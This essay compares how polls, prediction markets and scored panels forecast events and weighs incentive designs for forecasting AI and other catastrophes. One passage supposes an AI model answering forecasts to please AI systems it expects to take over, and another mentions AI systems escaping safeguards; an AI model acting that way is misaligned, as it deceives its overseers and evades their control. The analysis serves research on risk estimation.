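In a scored poll, forecasters state probabilities and the organiser ranks them by Brier score. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, describes the first large experiment to compare such polls with prediction markets. The researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a poll or a market, and the participants forecast 261 events over two seasons of a geopolitical tournament. Traders competed for rank by earnings, so both groups had a reputational incentive.

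The market's prices beat the simple average of the poll forecasts. But the polls were more accurate than the market when forecasters worked in teams and an algorithm combined their answers. The algorithm gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then recalibrated the result. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov puts the reduction in error at 10–20%. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions, when a market has the most trouble getting traders to tie up their stakes.

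Random assignment means the difference didn't come from who took part. It could have come from the teamwork or the algorithm, neither of which is an incentive. Atanasov also says nobody knows whether large real-money rewards and thousands of traders would have helped the market catch up.

In later work, Atanasov and colleagues found that small crowds of elite forecasters were more accurate than larger, less selective ones, while markets and polls were equally accurate. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) therefore suggests that forecasters' skill may matter more than how an organiser collects or combines their forecasts.

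Market prices leave out some of what traders know. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) found that combining prices with traders' stated beliefs predicted events significantly better than prices alone. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues) compared markets with polls and statistical models on thousands of sporting events and films, and found that the markets' advantage was small.

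### Recent comparisons on the same questions

*Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* compares the two sites on 64 yes-or-no questions that appeared on both. Metaculus had a mean Brier score of 0.084 and Manifold 0.107, a statistically significant difference. The questions were not a random sample, and the sites have different users as well as different rewards.

Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compared Polymarket with a panel of professional superforecasters on 25 meetings of four central banks. Each source gave daily probabilities that the bank would raise, hold or cut interest rates, for an average of about ten weeks per meeting. The superforecasters were more accurate, with an average Brier score per meeting of 0.102 against Polymarket's 0.126, and they had the better score on 76% of the 1,756 days.

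Those days are far from independent, because a forecaster who leads on Monday usually still leads on Tuesday, so the effective sample is closer to 25. Karvetski works for Good Judgment, the company whose superforecasters won. The comparison is between a selected panel and a market open to anyone, so it can't show that scores motivate people better than money does.

Neither comparison separates calibration from discrimination, so Manifold's and Polymarket's higher scores could mean either that their prices were systematically too high or too low, or that their traders knew less.

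Kalshi's record may say little about AI, because about 90% of the money that changes hands there is on sport, according to Asterisk.

### What XPT forecasters got right and wrong

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons, and the forecasts were up to three years old. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

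In its summary of the results, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual superforecasters and experts did not beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

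The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about improbable events that didn't happen. On such questions, a rule that always predicts no change scores very well, whether the true risks were 0.1% or 5%.

Participants expected much less AI progress than occurred. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual result.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
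|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column shows that the experts' forecasts made this set of results about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' did. The four results aren't independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models led to all of them, so they are much weaker evidence for the experts than four independent successes would be.

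The superforecasters did better on climate technology, where both groups expected too much. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology. The same tendency might explain their low estimates of AI extinction. If so, it will help their accuracy unless they have again underestimated how much AI will change.

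*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment that found a similar pattern, in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Metaculus users and Steinhardt were the best calibrated, and superforecasters on Hypermind underestimated progress the most. In the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated than before, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

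These results don't show who is right about catastrophe. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-range risk, but this is only weak evidence that skill and risk estimates are unrelated. Accuracy on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero.

A superforecaster who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics may still have judged its danger correctly, for example by expecting governments to stop a dangerous system in time. But LEAP's experts gave much higher estimates of catastrophe when they assumed rapid progress, so someone who expects too little progress may also expect too little risk.

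More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Researchers can score few long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy notes that many old predictions are too vague to judge, and that even when a prediction is precise, the statistics needed to check it may no longer exist. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) had the advantage of having asked the questions themselves. They asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 for the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether countries would split up or their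 borders would change.

These forecasters were effectively unrewarded for accuracy. The researchers describe no payment for it, and they promised the forecasters anonymity to spare them professional embarrassment, so accurate answers could not improve their reputations. The researchers asked for quick best guesses, and most people finished the nuclear questions in about an hour.

The researchers counted people as specialists if the topic was central to their work. The table gives average scores over all three horizons.

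| Topic and group | Error from miscalibration | Error from poor sorting | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.034 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.003 | 0.054 | 0.057 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.002 | 0.094 | 0.097 |
| Borders, others | 0.002 | 0.090 | 0.092 |

All the groups were well calibrated. The nuclear specialists had better Brier scores than the others because they were better at telling which countries would build a bomb. Based on figures from *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the specialists' 25-year forecasts would rank a country that built one above a country that didn't 97% of the time, compared with 89% for the other forecasters. The specialists' lead was larger for longer-range forecasts.

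Expertise on borders gave no such advantage. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* suggests this is because nuclear proliferation is a more technical subject, so an outsider has more to learn. It is hard to say which subject AI catastrophe resembles more, because it involves both the technical work of building a dangerous system and the political question of whether governments and companies would contain it.

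Tetlock and colleagues expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers they study, because a frightening subject makes its experts more important, but they found the opposite on nuclear weapons. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for other forecasters. This is some evidence against the suspicion that AI experts inflate their estimates to make their field seem important. But anonymous forecasters gain nothing by exaggerating, so the result is only weak evidence about experts who publish estimates under their own names.

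The study has serious limits, which its authors list. The samples were tiny, the period was fairly peaceful, and the researchers chose topics on which forecasters had a fair chance of doing well. Neither kind of event was rare, since over 25 years the answer was "yes" in 12% of cases for the nuclear questions and 23% for the border questions. Forecasters also had to answer in multiples of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. This scale can't distinguish a forecaster who believes 3% from one who believes 0.38%.

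Accuracy fell as forecasts reached further into the future, two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues extended the curves and project that border forecasts would be no better than answering 50% to every question soon after the 50-year mark, a shorter horizon than the 74 years for questions about AI in 2100.

### From short-range skill to catastrophe

People who trust the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% usually point to the superforecasters' record. That record matters only if their skill carries over from short-term forecasts to long-term ones, from politics to AI, and from ordinary events to very rare ones.

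Forecasting skill does last for a while. In the Scientific American article, Atanasov says that a record of about 20 questions was enough to help the researchers' algorithm weight some people's forecasts more heavily than others. The Good Judgment Project chose its superforecasters after seasons of about nine months with more than 100 questions, and Tetlock and colleagues cite research suggesting that such selection improves short-range accuracy by 25–40%. There is much less evidence on whether skill lasts for decades. The nuclear specialists kept their lead for 25 years, but the researchers had identified them by their work rather than by their forecasting scores. In *Forecasters*, niplav (2024) lists as an open question in the field whether good short-range forecasters are also good at long-range forecasting.

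The evidence on other subjects is mixed. XPT superforecasters matched experts overall on subjects that few of the superforecasters had studied, so general forecasting skill does carry over, but they did worse than the experts on AI benchmarks. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* found surprisingly few studies that compare the two groups, and in the best of those studies, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well.

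The same review corrects a popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. That figure compares the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts with the analysts' prediction market, so part of the gap came from how the forecasts were combined. A superforecaster's record is therefore a good reason to prefer her estimate to that of a random member of the public, but it gives little reason to prefer it to an AI expert's.

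Rare events are the hardest case. In 1997 Tetlock and colleagues also asked how likely it was that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear specialists gave an average of 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, compared with 13% and 18% for the other forecasters. The researchers then calculated how both groups would have scored if history had gone differently.

| What happened | Specialists' Brier score | Others' Brier score |
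|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war by 2022 (the actual outcome) | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear war between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The specialists have the better record because there was no war, and a single war would have reversed the ranking. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the risk was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the world had a 28% chance of avoiding war for those 25 years. The specialists' good record on which countries would build a bomb is some reason to trust them on war too, but their better score on the war question adds very little.

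### How many rare events it would take

Suppose an organiser asks about *n* unrelated events. One forecaster gives each a probability *a* and another gives each a lower probability *b*. If *k* of the events happen, the first forecaster's total Brier penalty is smaller than the second's by

(*a* − *b*)(2*k* − *n*(*a* + *b*)).

The forecaster who gave the higher probability therefore has the better score only if the share of events that happen, *k*/*n*, is above the midpoint between the two forecasts. For forecasts of 1% and 0.1%, the midpoint is 0.55%. Under the logarithmic score, the share only has to be above about 0.39%, because that score penalizes the lower forecast more heavily for each event that happens.

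The table shows how often the forecaster who says 1% would come out ahead if she were right.

| Events | Average number that happen | Chance she leads on Brier score | Chance she leads on logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0.38 | 32% | 32% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 300 | 3 | 80% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 93% | 99% |

Thirty-eight XPT questions have resolved. With that many events, a forecaster whose probabilities were ten times too low would look better than an accurate one about two times in three, because none of the events would have happened.

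The organiser also needs to avoid favouring the 1% forecaster if the true probability is 0.1%. With about 630 events, he could side with her if at least three happen and with her rival otherwise. He would have at most a 5% chance of being wrong, whichever forecaster was right. A stricter test, requiring the 1% forecaster's expected Brier lead to be two standard deviations, would take about 1,960 events.

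An organiser who found 20 such events a year would need more than 31 years to reach 630. The events would also have to be independent. If they came in groups of ten that always happened or failed to happen together, the organiser would need 6,300. Even then, the organiser would know only who was better at forecasting events like those, perhaps coups or industrial accidents, not who was better at forecasting extinction.

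### Which rewards have the best record

The answer depends on how far ahead the forecasts look.

| Horizon | Best record | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Real-money and play-money markets, tied | Subjects that need original research |
| Weeks to months | Scored polls of skilled people, with an algorithm to combine their answers | Large real-money rewards with random assignment |
| Up to three years | Extending the trend, which XPT medians did not beat | The same questions under different rewards |
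| 5 to 25 years | Anonymous specialists without rewards, on nuclear weapons only | Any group with a reward for accuracy |
| More than 25 years | None | Everything |

For questions that resolve within a year, the evidence is strongest for scored polls, though selecting good forecasters and combining their forecasts probably explains much of the polls' success. Karger's first study is better evidence about the effect of payment itself because it was randomised. In that study, Brier and reciprocal scoring both produced more accurate forecasts than a lottery did.

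Over horizons of 5 to 25 years, unrewarded forecasts have the best record only because there are no rewarded forecasts to compare them with. A tournament that paid for accuracy might have produced better forecasts, or its participants might have lost interest long before they were paid.

No reward scheme has a track record of forecasting catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, at any horizon. The 1997 forecasts of nuclear war come closest, and the last of them will resolve in 2097. The specialists gave a 40% chance of nuclear war by then and the other forecasters 42%, so even that outcome will show almost nothing about which group was more accurate.

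## Designs that pay before or without a catastrophe

Several people have proposed paying forecasters long before a question about catastrophe resolves, or basing the payment on something other than whether the catastrophe happens. A good design would have to overcome three problems: payment comes decades after the forecast, it is worthless after a catastrophe, and catastrophes are too rare to show which forecasters were right.

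### Paying the pessimist first

In a bet on the end of the world, the optimist can pay the pessimist at the start. The pessimist can then spend the money before any catastrophe, and repays more if the world survives. *Betting on bad futures* credits the idea to a 2012 post by the economist Garett Jones.

The best-known example is a bet between the economist Bryan Caplan (2017) and Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether misaligned AI will end the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface on that date in 2030.

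Suppose a pessimist would value $1 now and *G* inflation-adjusted dollars in 2030 equally if she were sure of surviving. The bet gives her $100 now. If she puts the probability of doom at *p*, her expected repayment is worth (1 − *p*) × $200 / *G* today, so she breaks even when *p* = 1 − *G*/2. At a real interest rate of 2%, *G* is 1.02¹³, or 1.29, and the break-even probability is about 35%.

| Real interest rate | Break-even probability of doom |
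|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

Each side's best choice can depend on interest rates rather than beliefs about AI, so the bet doesn't show that Yudkowsky's probability was above 35% and Caplan's below it. A pessimist who can borrow $100 from a bank at 2% will owe $129 in 2030 rather than the $200 due under the bet, so she should choose the bank whatever she believes about AI. If Caplan had saved the $100 at 2%, he would have had $129 if the world survived and nothing of use if it didn't. The bet gives him $200 or nothing, so he should prefer it even if he thinks doom is 90% likely. Caplan described it as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

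Yudkowsky's motives make the bet even harder to interpret. In a comment under Caplan's post, he said that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and that he wanted to use Caplan's luck to save the world. He warned readers not to assume that he held a strong view about 2030.

### Default, and the option of borrowing

The optimist also has to collect repayment from someone who doesn't expect to need savings again. If the pessimist thinks she has only an 80% chance of repaying even if the world survives, her break-even probability of catastrophe in the 2017 bet falls from 35% to 19%. Her willingness to accept the terms could therefore reflect either a fear of doom or a relaxed attitude to debt.

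*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* describes a larger bet from 2024. The optimist gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe him €20,000 plus inflation. The optimist assumed he could earn a 5% real return elsewhere, so he needed to recover at least 60% of the promised money to come out ahead. He expected to recover about 90%.

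Collateral would protect the optimist, but a pessimist who locks up €20,000 to receive €10,000 has less to spend than before. A house would be better collateral in principle, because the owner can live in it while it secures the debt. Colbourn had heard, however, that a court probably wouldn't enforce such a contract, so the bet relies on his reputation.

Commenters objected that Colbourn could have borrowed the money. He replied that banks had refused him because he had no stable income, and that his only option was a loan secured on cryptocurrency at about 10% interest, which could rise. At a constant 10%, he would have owed about €14,200 by the end of 2027, much less than under the bet. He also wanted to show publicly how serious he was, and he thought €10,000 would do far more good for PauseAI in 2024 than nearly twice as much in 2027. His estimate of doom was around 50–60%, but someone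 with the same motives might accept the same terms with a much lower estimate.

Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports that Colbourn has now taken a version of the 2017 bet too. Colbourn received $250 and owes $500 plus inflation in 2030. Because the bet runs for less than four years, it amounts to a loan at a real interest rate of 19% or more a year. Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, and he thinks they would if they took their own view seriously.

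This is a fair challenge to people who expect doom within three years and can find a lender, but it is weak against more moderate estimates. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is about 1.1% a year, which lowers the effective interest rate on a 5% loan to about 4%. Few people would remortgage their homes for a discount that small, and those who hope to prevent the disaster have reasons to stay solvent.

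In a less famous bet, a commenter on the 2017 post paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. Yudkowsky will owe the commenter $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates misaligned superintelligence and the world is not destroyed. This avoids part of the problem, because no bank offers a loan that the borrower repays only in that case. Ignoring interest, the bet favors Yudkowsky if the chance of that combination is below 1%. But he could put the chance that low either because he expects such an AI to kill everyone or because he doubts that anyone will build one.

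### Tickets to a shelter

An organiser could offer a reward that people would want during a disaster, instead of paying them before one. In *Refuge Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed letting people trade tickets to a well-stocked shelter, perhaps in a mine, for particular future dates. A ticket would become more valuable as danger approached, so its price could serve as a warning even of events that few people would survive.

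The price would also depend on interest rates and on how rich people were. In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson therefore pairs each shelter with an equally basic hotel that offers no protection, and gauges the danger by how many hotel tickets it takes to buy one shelter ticket. He estimates that a $2 million shelter could keep 36 people alive for four years.

Suppose a hotel stay is worth $100, a place in a shelter during a disaster is worth $1 million, and the chance of a disaster on the ticket's date is 1 in 10,000. The shelter ticket is then worth about $200, or two hotel tickets. But if buyers valued the place at $10 million, a risk of 1 in 100,000 would produce the same ratio. The ratio measures what people will pay for protection, which depends on both the probability of a disaster and the value they place on surviving.

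Changes in the ratio could be more informative. Hanson suggests tickets valid only if a government adopts a certain policy, and others valid only if it doesn't. If the shelter premium were much lower with the policy than without it, traders would presumably think the policy made disaster less likely. This inference still requires traders to expect guards to honour the tickets, and not to expect the policy to change whether they do.

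For AI, the greater difficulty is that a shelter may not help. Fox points out in *Bets on an Extreme Future* that tickets matter only if their holders have time to reach a shelter that can protect them. A shelter might save people from an engineered virus released with an AI's help, but it would do little against an AI system that controlled the surface indefinitely. The ticket price would therefore not reflect the risk of some of the scenarios that worry people most.

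### Paying for a forecast of a forecast

Fox also suggests betting on how people will bet when they are closer to the event and know more. An organiser could promise to pay forecasters at the end of 2030 for predicting what a panel will then say about AI extinction by 2100. At 4% interest, compounded continuously, $1,000 due in four years is worth $852 today, compared with $52 if due in 2100. Forecasters could also spend the money before any extinction that happened after 2030.

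The organiser has to correct for the risk that falls before the panel gives its estimate. Suppose the risk to 2100 is 10%, and one of those ten percentage points falls before the end of 2030. If humanity reaches that date, nine points of risk remain out of 99, so a forecaster should expect the surviving panel to estimate 9.1% on average. To recover today's risk, the organiser multiplies that estimate by the 99% chance of reaching the date and adds the 1% risk before it: 1% + 99% × 9.1% = 10%.

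Nobody can usefully pay forecasters to estimate that 1%, so the estimate has to come from an unrewarded report. This hardly matters if most of the risk is distant. But if eight of the ten percentage points fell before 2030, the surviving panel would say 2.2%, and the rewarded forecast would leave out most of the risk.

A longer chain might have a panel every five years, each paid for predicting the next panel's forecast. The 2095 panel, as the last, would forecast extinction by 2100 directly. If its members were paid according to the outcome, they would do best to report zero. The 2090 panel would foresee this and also report zero, as would every earlier panel back to today's. The organiser therefore has to leave the final forecast unscored and rely on the last panel to be honest and careful without a reward. The earlier panels are then paid, in effect, to predict the last panel's opinion.

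Arun's *Recursive forecasting* describes a similar chain for AI models that care only about rewards they receive soon after answering. Arun says the final step must be scored against the real outcome, because otherwise the model could give arbitrary answers as long as its later answers agreed. The method therefore can't be trusted on AI takeover, since a model might expect the victorious AI systems to control its rewards and answer to please them. Arun recommends using the chain for events whose outcomes will be known well before a takeover, such as the first failures of safeguards on AI systems.

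With human panels, an honest final panel would prevent forecasters from settling on any number they liked, as they can under reciprocal scoring. But small biases could accumulate. The five-year version has 14 predictions of other panels between now and 2095. If each were 5% lower than it should be, today's forecast would be about half the last panel's.

### Chains of markets

*Iterative Prediction Markets* proposes the same idea for traders, with each year's market settling on the next year's. Some evidence favors short markets. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites a study by Page and Clemen of more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets, which found that prices were reasonably well calibrated close to the deadline but significantly biased further from it.

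The original proposal settled each market according to whether the next one leaned towards "yes" or "no". A reader pointed out that if the final question were whether a die would land on six, every earlier market would fall to 0%, because the last one would never lean towards "yes". The earlier markets would also put a 10% risk of extinction at 0%. Settling each market at the next one's price would avoid this.

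Even then, a chain may add little to an ordinary market. In the discussion of *Higher-order forecasts*, one commenter noted that traders in a busy market can already buy today and sell next week. In a quiet market, they have little reason to expect next year's price to be right, so they can't profit by predicting the correct probability. Chains seem more promising for scored panels, whose members don't have to tie up money.

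Manifold has run markets that resemble a single link of a chain. In *ML researchers’ median probability of existential risk from AI*, traders predicted what the latest survey at a major AI conference would show by June 2025. The 14 traders put the median at 23%, although the AI Impacts medians for 2023 were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. One commenter explained that people had little to gain by correcting the price, because the realistic range was narrow compared with the mana they had to commit. Another Manifold market depended on the next survey after 2022, and a trader pointed out that AI Impacts had already conducted one in 2023. An organiser who wants a chain should commission the later panel in advance.

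### Asking survivors how dangerous it was

Two linked markets on Manifold instead rely on a panel in 2100 to look back and judge what the risk had been. If humanity survives, experts will estimate the probability that it would survive from 2024 to 2100. They will express their estimate as a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability with two numbers, alpha and beta. The average probability of survival is alpha / (alpha + beta), and under the usual updating rule, each observed survival adds 1 to alpha.

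The experts will know that humanity survived, which people in 2024 did not. To remove that evidence, Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what alpha will we retroactively assign* settles at the experts' alpha minus 1. Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign* settles at their beta, unchanged. If the experts choose an alpha of 10 and a beta of 1, the implied risk is 1/11, or 9.1%. Reducing alpha to 9 raises the risk to 1/10, or 10%.

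That correction is enough if survival is all the experts have learned. By 2100, though, they may also know how hard it was to control AI. Suppose control is equally likely to be easy, with no risk of catastrophe, or hard, with a 90% risk. The risk today is then 45%. Control was easy in most of the worlds that survive, so if experts can tell which kind of world they live in, their answers will average only 8.2% across those worlds. The correction does little to fix this, because subtracting 1 from alpha barely changes the answer of an expert who is sure of the facts.

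The payment also still comes in 2100. The beta market had three traders and a value of 2.2, and the alpha market had no traders and a value of 1. Those values imply a 69% risk of extinction, but there were too few traders for that figure to be reliable. In an AI-specific market on Manifold, traders predict what probability experts in 2100 will think people should have assigned in 2023 to AI causing extinction or a worse fate before 2075. The market stood at 38%, and its description contains no correction for survival.

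### Smaller harms and near misses

An organiser can also score forecasts of events that people will survive, then use them to estimate the larger danger. With *A* for a precursor, such as a serious AI accident, and *C* for the catastrophe,

P(*C*) = P(*A*) × P(*C* if *A*) + P(not *A*) × P(*C* if not *A*).

Suppose the precursor has a 10% chance of happening, and the catastrophe has a 20% chance if the precursor happens and a 1% chance otherwise. The total chance of catastrophe is then 2.9%. If the 20% should have been 2%, the total is 1.1%. An organiser can test the 10% by scoring forecasts of the precursor, but if the catastrophe is extinction, the organiser can't test the step from precursor to catastrophe, and so can't find out whether 20% or 2% was right.

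Karger and colleagues propose clusters of early-warning questions, chosen because each should be strongly related to the long-run outcome but only weakly to the other questions. They accept that this helps only if the events in the questions are precursors of that outcome, and they get their first candidates from informed people's hunches.

One can also take the step by extrapolating from the sizes of past disasters. *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson, 2007) reports that for many kinds of disaster, the chance of exceeding a severity *s* is roughly proportional to *s* to the power −α. The smaller α is, the more common huge disasters are relative to small ones. The table assumes a 10% chance that AI kills at least a million people and shows the implied chance that it kills at least 800 million, about a tenth of humanity.

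| If AI disasters followed the pattern of deaths from | α | Chance of at least 800 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Whooping cough and measles | 0.26 | 1.8% |
| Wars | 0.41 | 0.65% |
| Hurricanes | 0.58 | 0.21% |
| Terrorist attacks | 1.4 | 0.0009% |

Depending on the row, the same forecast of the smaller harm gives answers that differ by a factor of about 2,000, and nobody knows which row fits AI. Hanson also warns that each α is known only for disasters of the sizes in the data. *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe* includes a similar caveat about estimates based on market prices, because very big disasters may not follow the pattern of small ones.

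Precursors can also make people safer by prompting governments to act. Suppose that after an AI accident the chance of catastrophe would be 20% if governments did nothing and 2% if they acted. If there is a 70% chance that they act, the risk after the accident is 7.4%. The accident could even lower the risk, if governments would otherwise have waited until it was too late. Forecasts can also prompt preventive action. A forecaster who gives an accident a 30% chance, and so persuades a company to prevent it, gets a worse Brier score than one who said 5%. Arun describes the opposite danger, that AI companies could race because they read a forecast that their rivals will race ahead.

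A precursor closer to the catastrophe is a more reliable guide to the catastrophe's probability, but it gives forecasters less incentive to report accurately because extinction is more likely to come before they are paid. If a precursor has a 10% chance of happening, and extinction follows before payment in half of those cases, λ is 0.5 and a self-interested forecaster does best by reporting 5.3%. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* makes the same point about market prices and predicts that traders will overvalue events that make extinction less likely.

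In *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, Stuart Armstrong recommends markets in near misses, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, or a conventional war between nuclear powers. He worries that people who overestimate the probability of a catastrophe gradually lose their money, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until the catastrophe happens. Near misses happen often enough that both groups would lose money on their errors.

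Asking about near misses instead of disasters could make it much easier to tell forecasters apart. If near misses were 20 times as likely as the disasters, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% would become 20% and 2%, and an organiser would need 30 independent events instead of about 630 to distinguish the two forecasters. But a count of near misses is ambiguous. If engineers stop ten AI systems from escaping in a year, that could mean escapes are becoming common or the safeguards are working. The ratio of near misses to catastrophes is also still a guess.

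### What each design elicits

| Design | Is the delay short? | Does the reward keep its value? | Are there enough events to check? | What people reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precursors and near misses | Yes | Mostly | Yes, for the smaller events | A probability of a smaller event |
| Chained forecasts | Yes, before the last link | Yes, if people survive to the next panel | No | A prediction of later opinion |
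| Panel in 2100 | No | Only if humanity survives | No | A prediction of later opinion |
| Refuge tickets | Yes, through resale | Yes, if the shelter works | No | Willingness to pay for protection |
| Advance payment | Yes for the pessimist, no for the optimist | The pessimist spends it first | No | Willingness to borrow |

The table lists the designs from most to least useful for estimating a probability. Precursors come first because only they allow events to show that a forecaster was wrong. Chained forecasts come next because they at least concern the catastrophe itself, and they rank above the panel in 2100 because forecasters would be paid soon enough to care about the money. Refuge tickets rank above advance payment because a change in their relative price might be evidence about danger, whereas a pessimist might take an advance-payment bet just because a bank won't lend to them.

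An organiser could combine the top two designs. Forecasters would predict whether a precursor will happen by 2030, what a panel will say about extinction if it does, and what the panel will say if it doesn't. The organiser could then score the first forecast and whichever of the other two applied. This would replace the untested step with a prediction of how informed people will judge it after seeing the evidence. Their judgement would still be an opinion, but forecasters would have a reason to predict it carefully.
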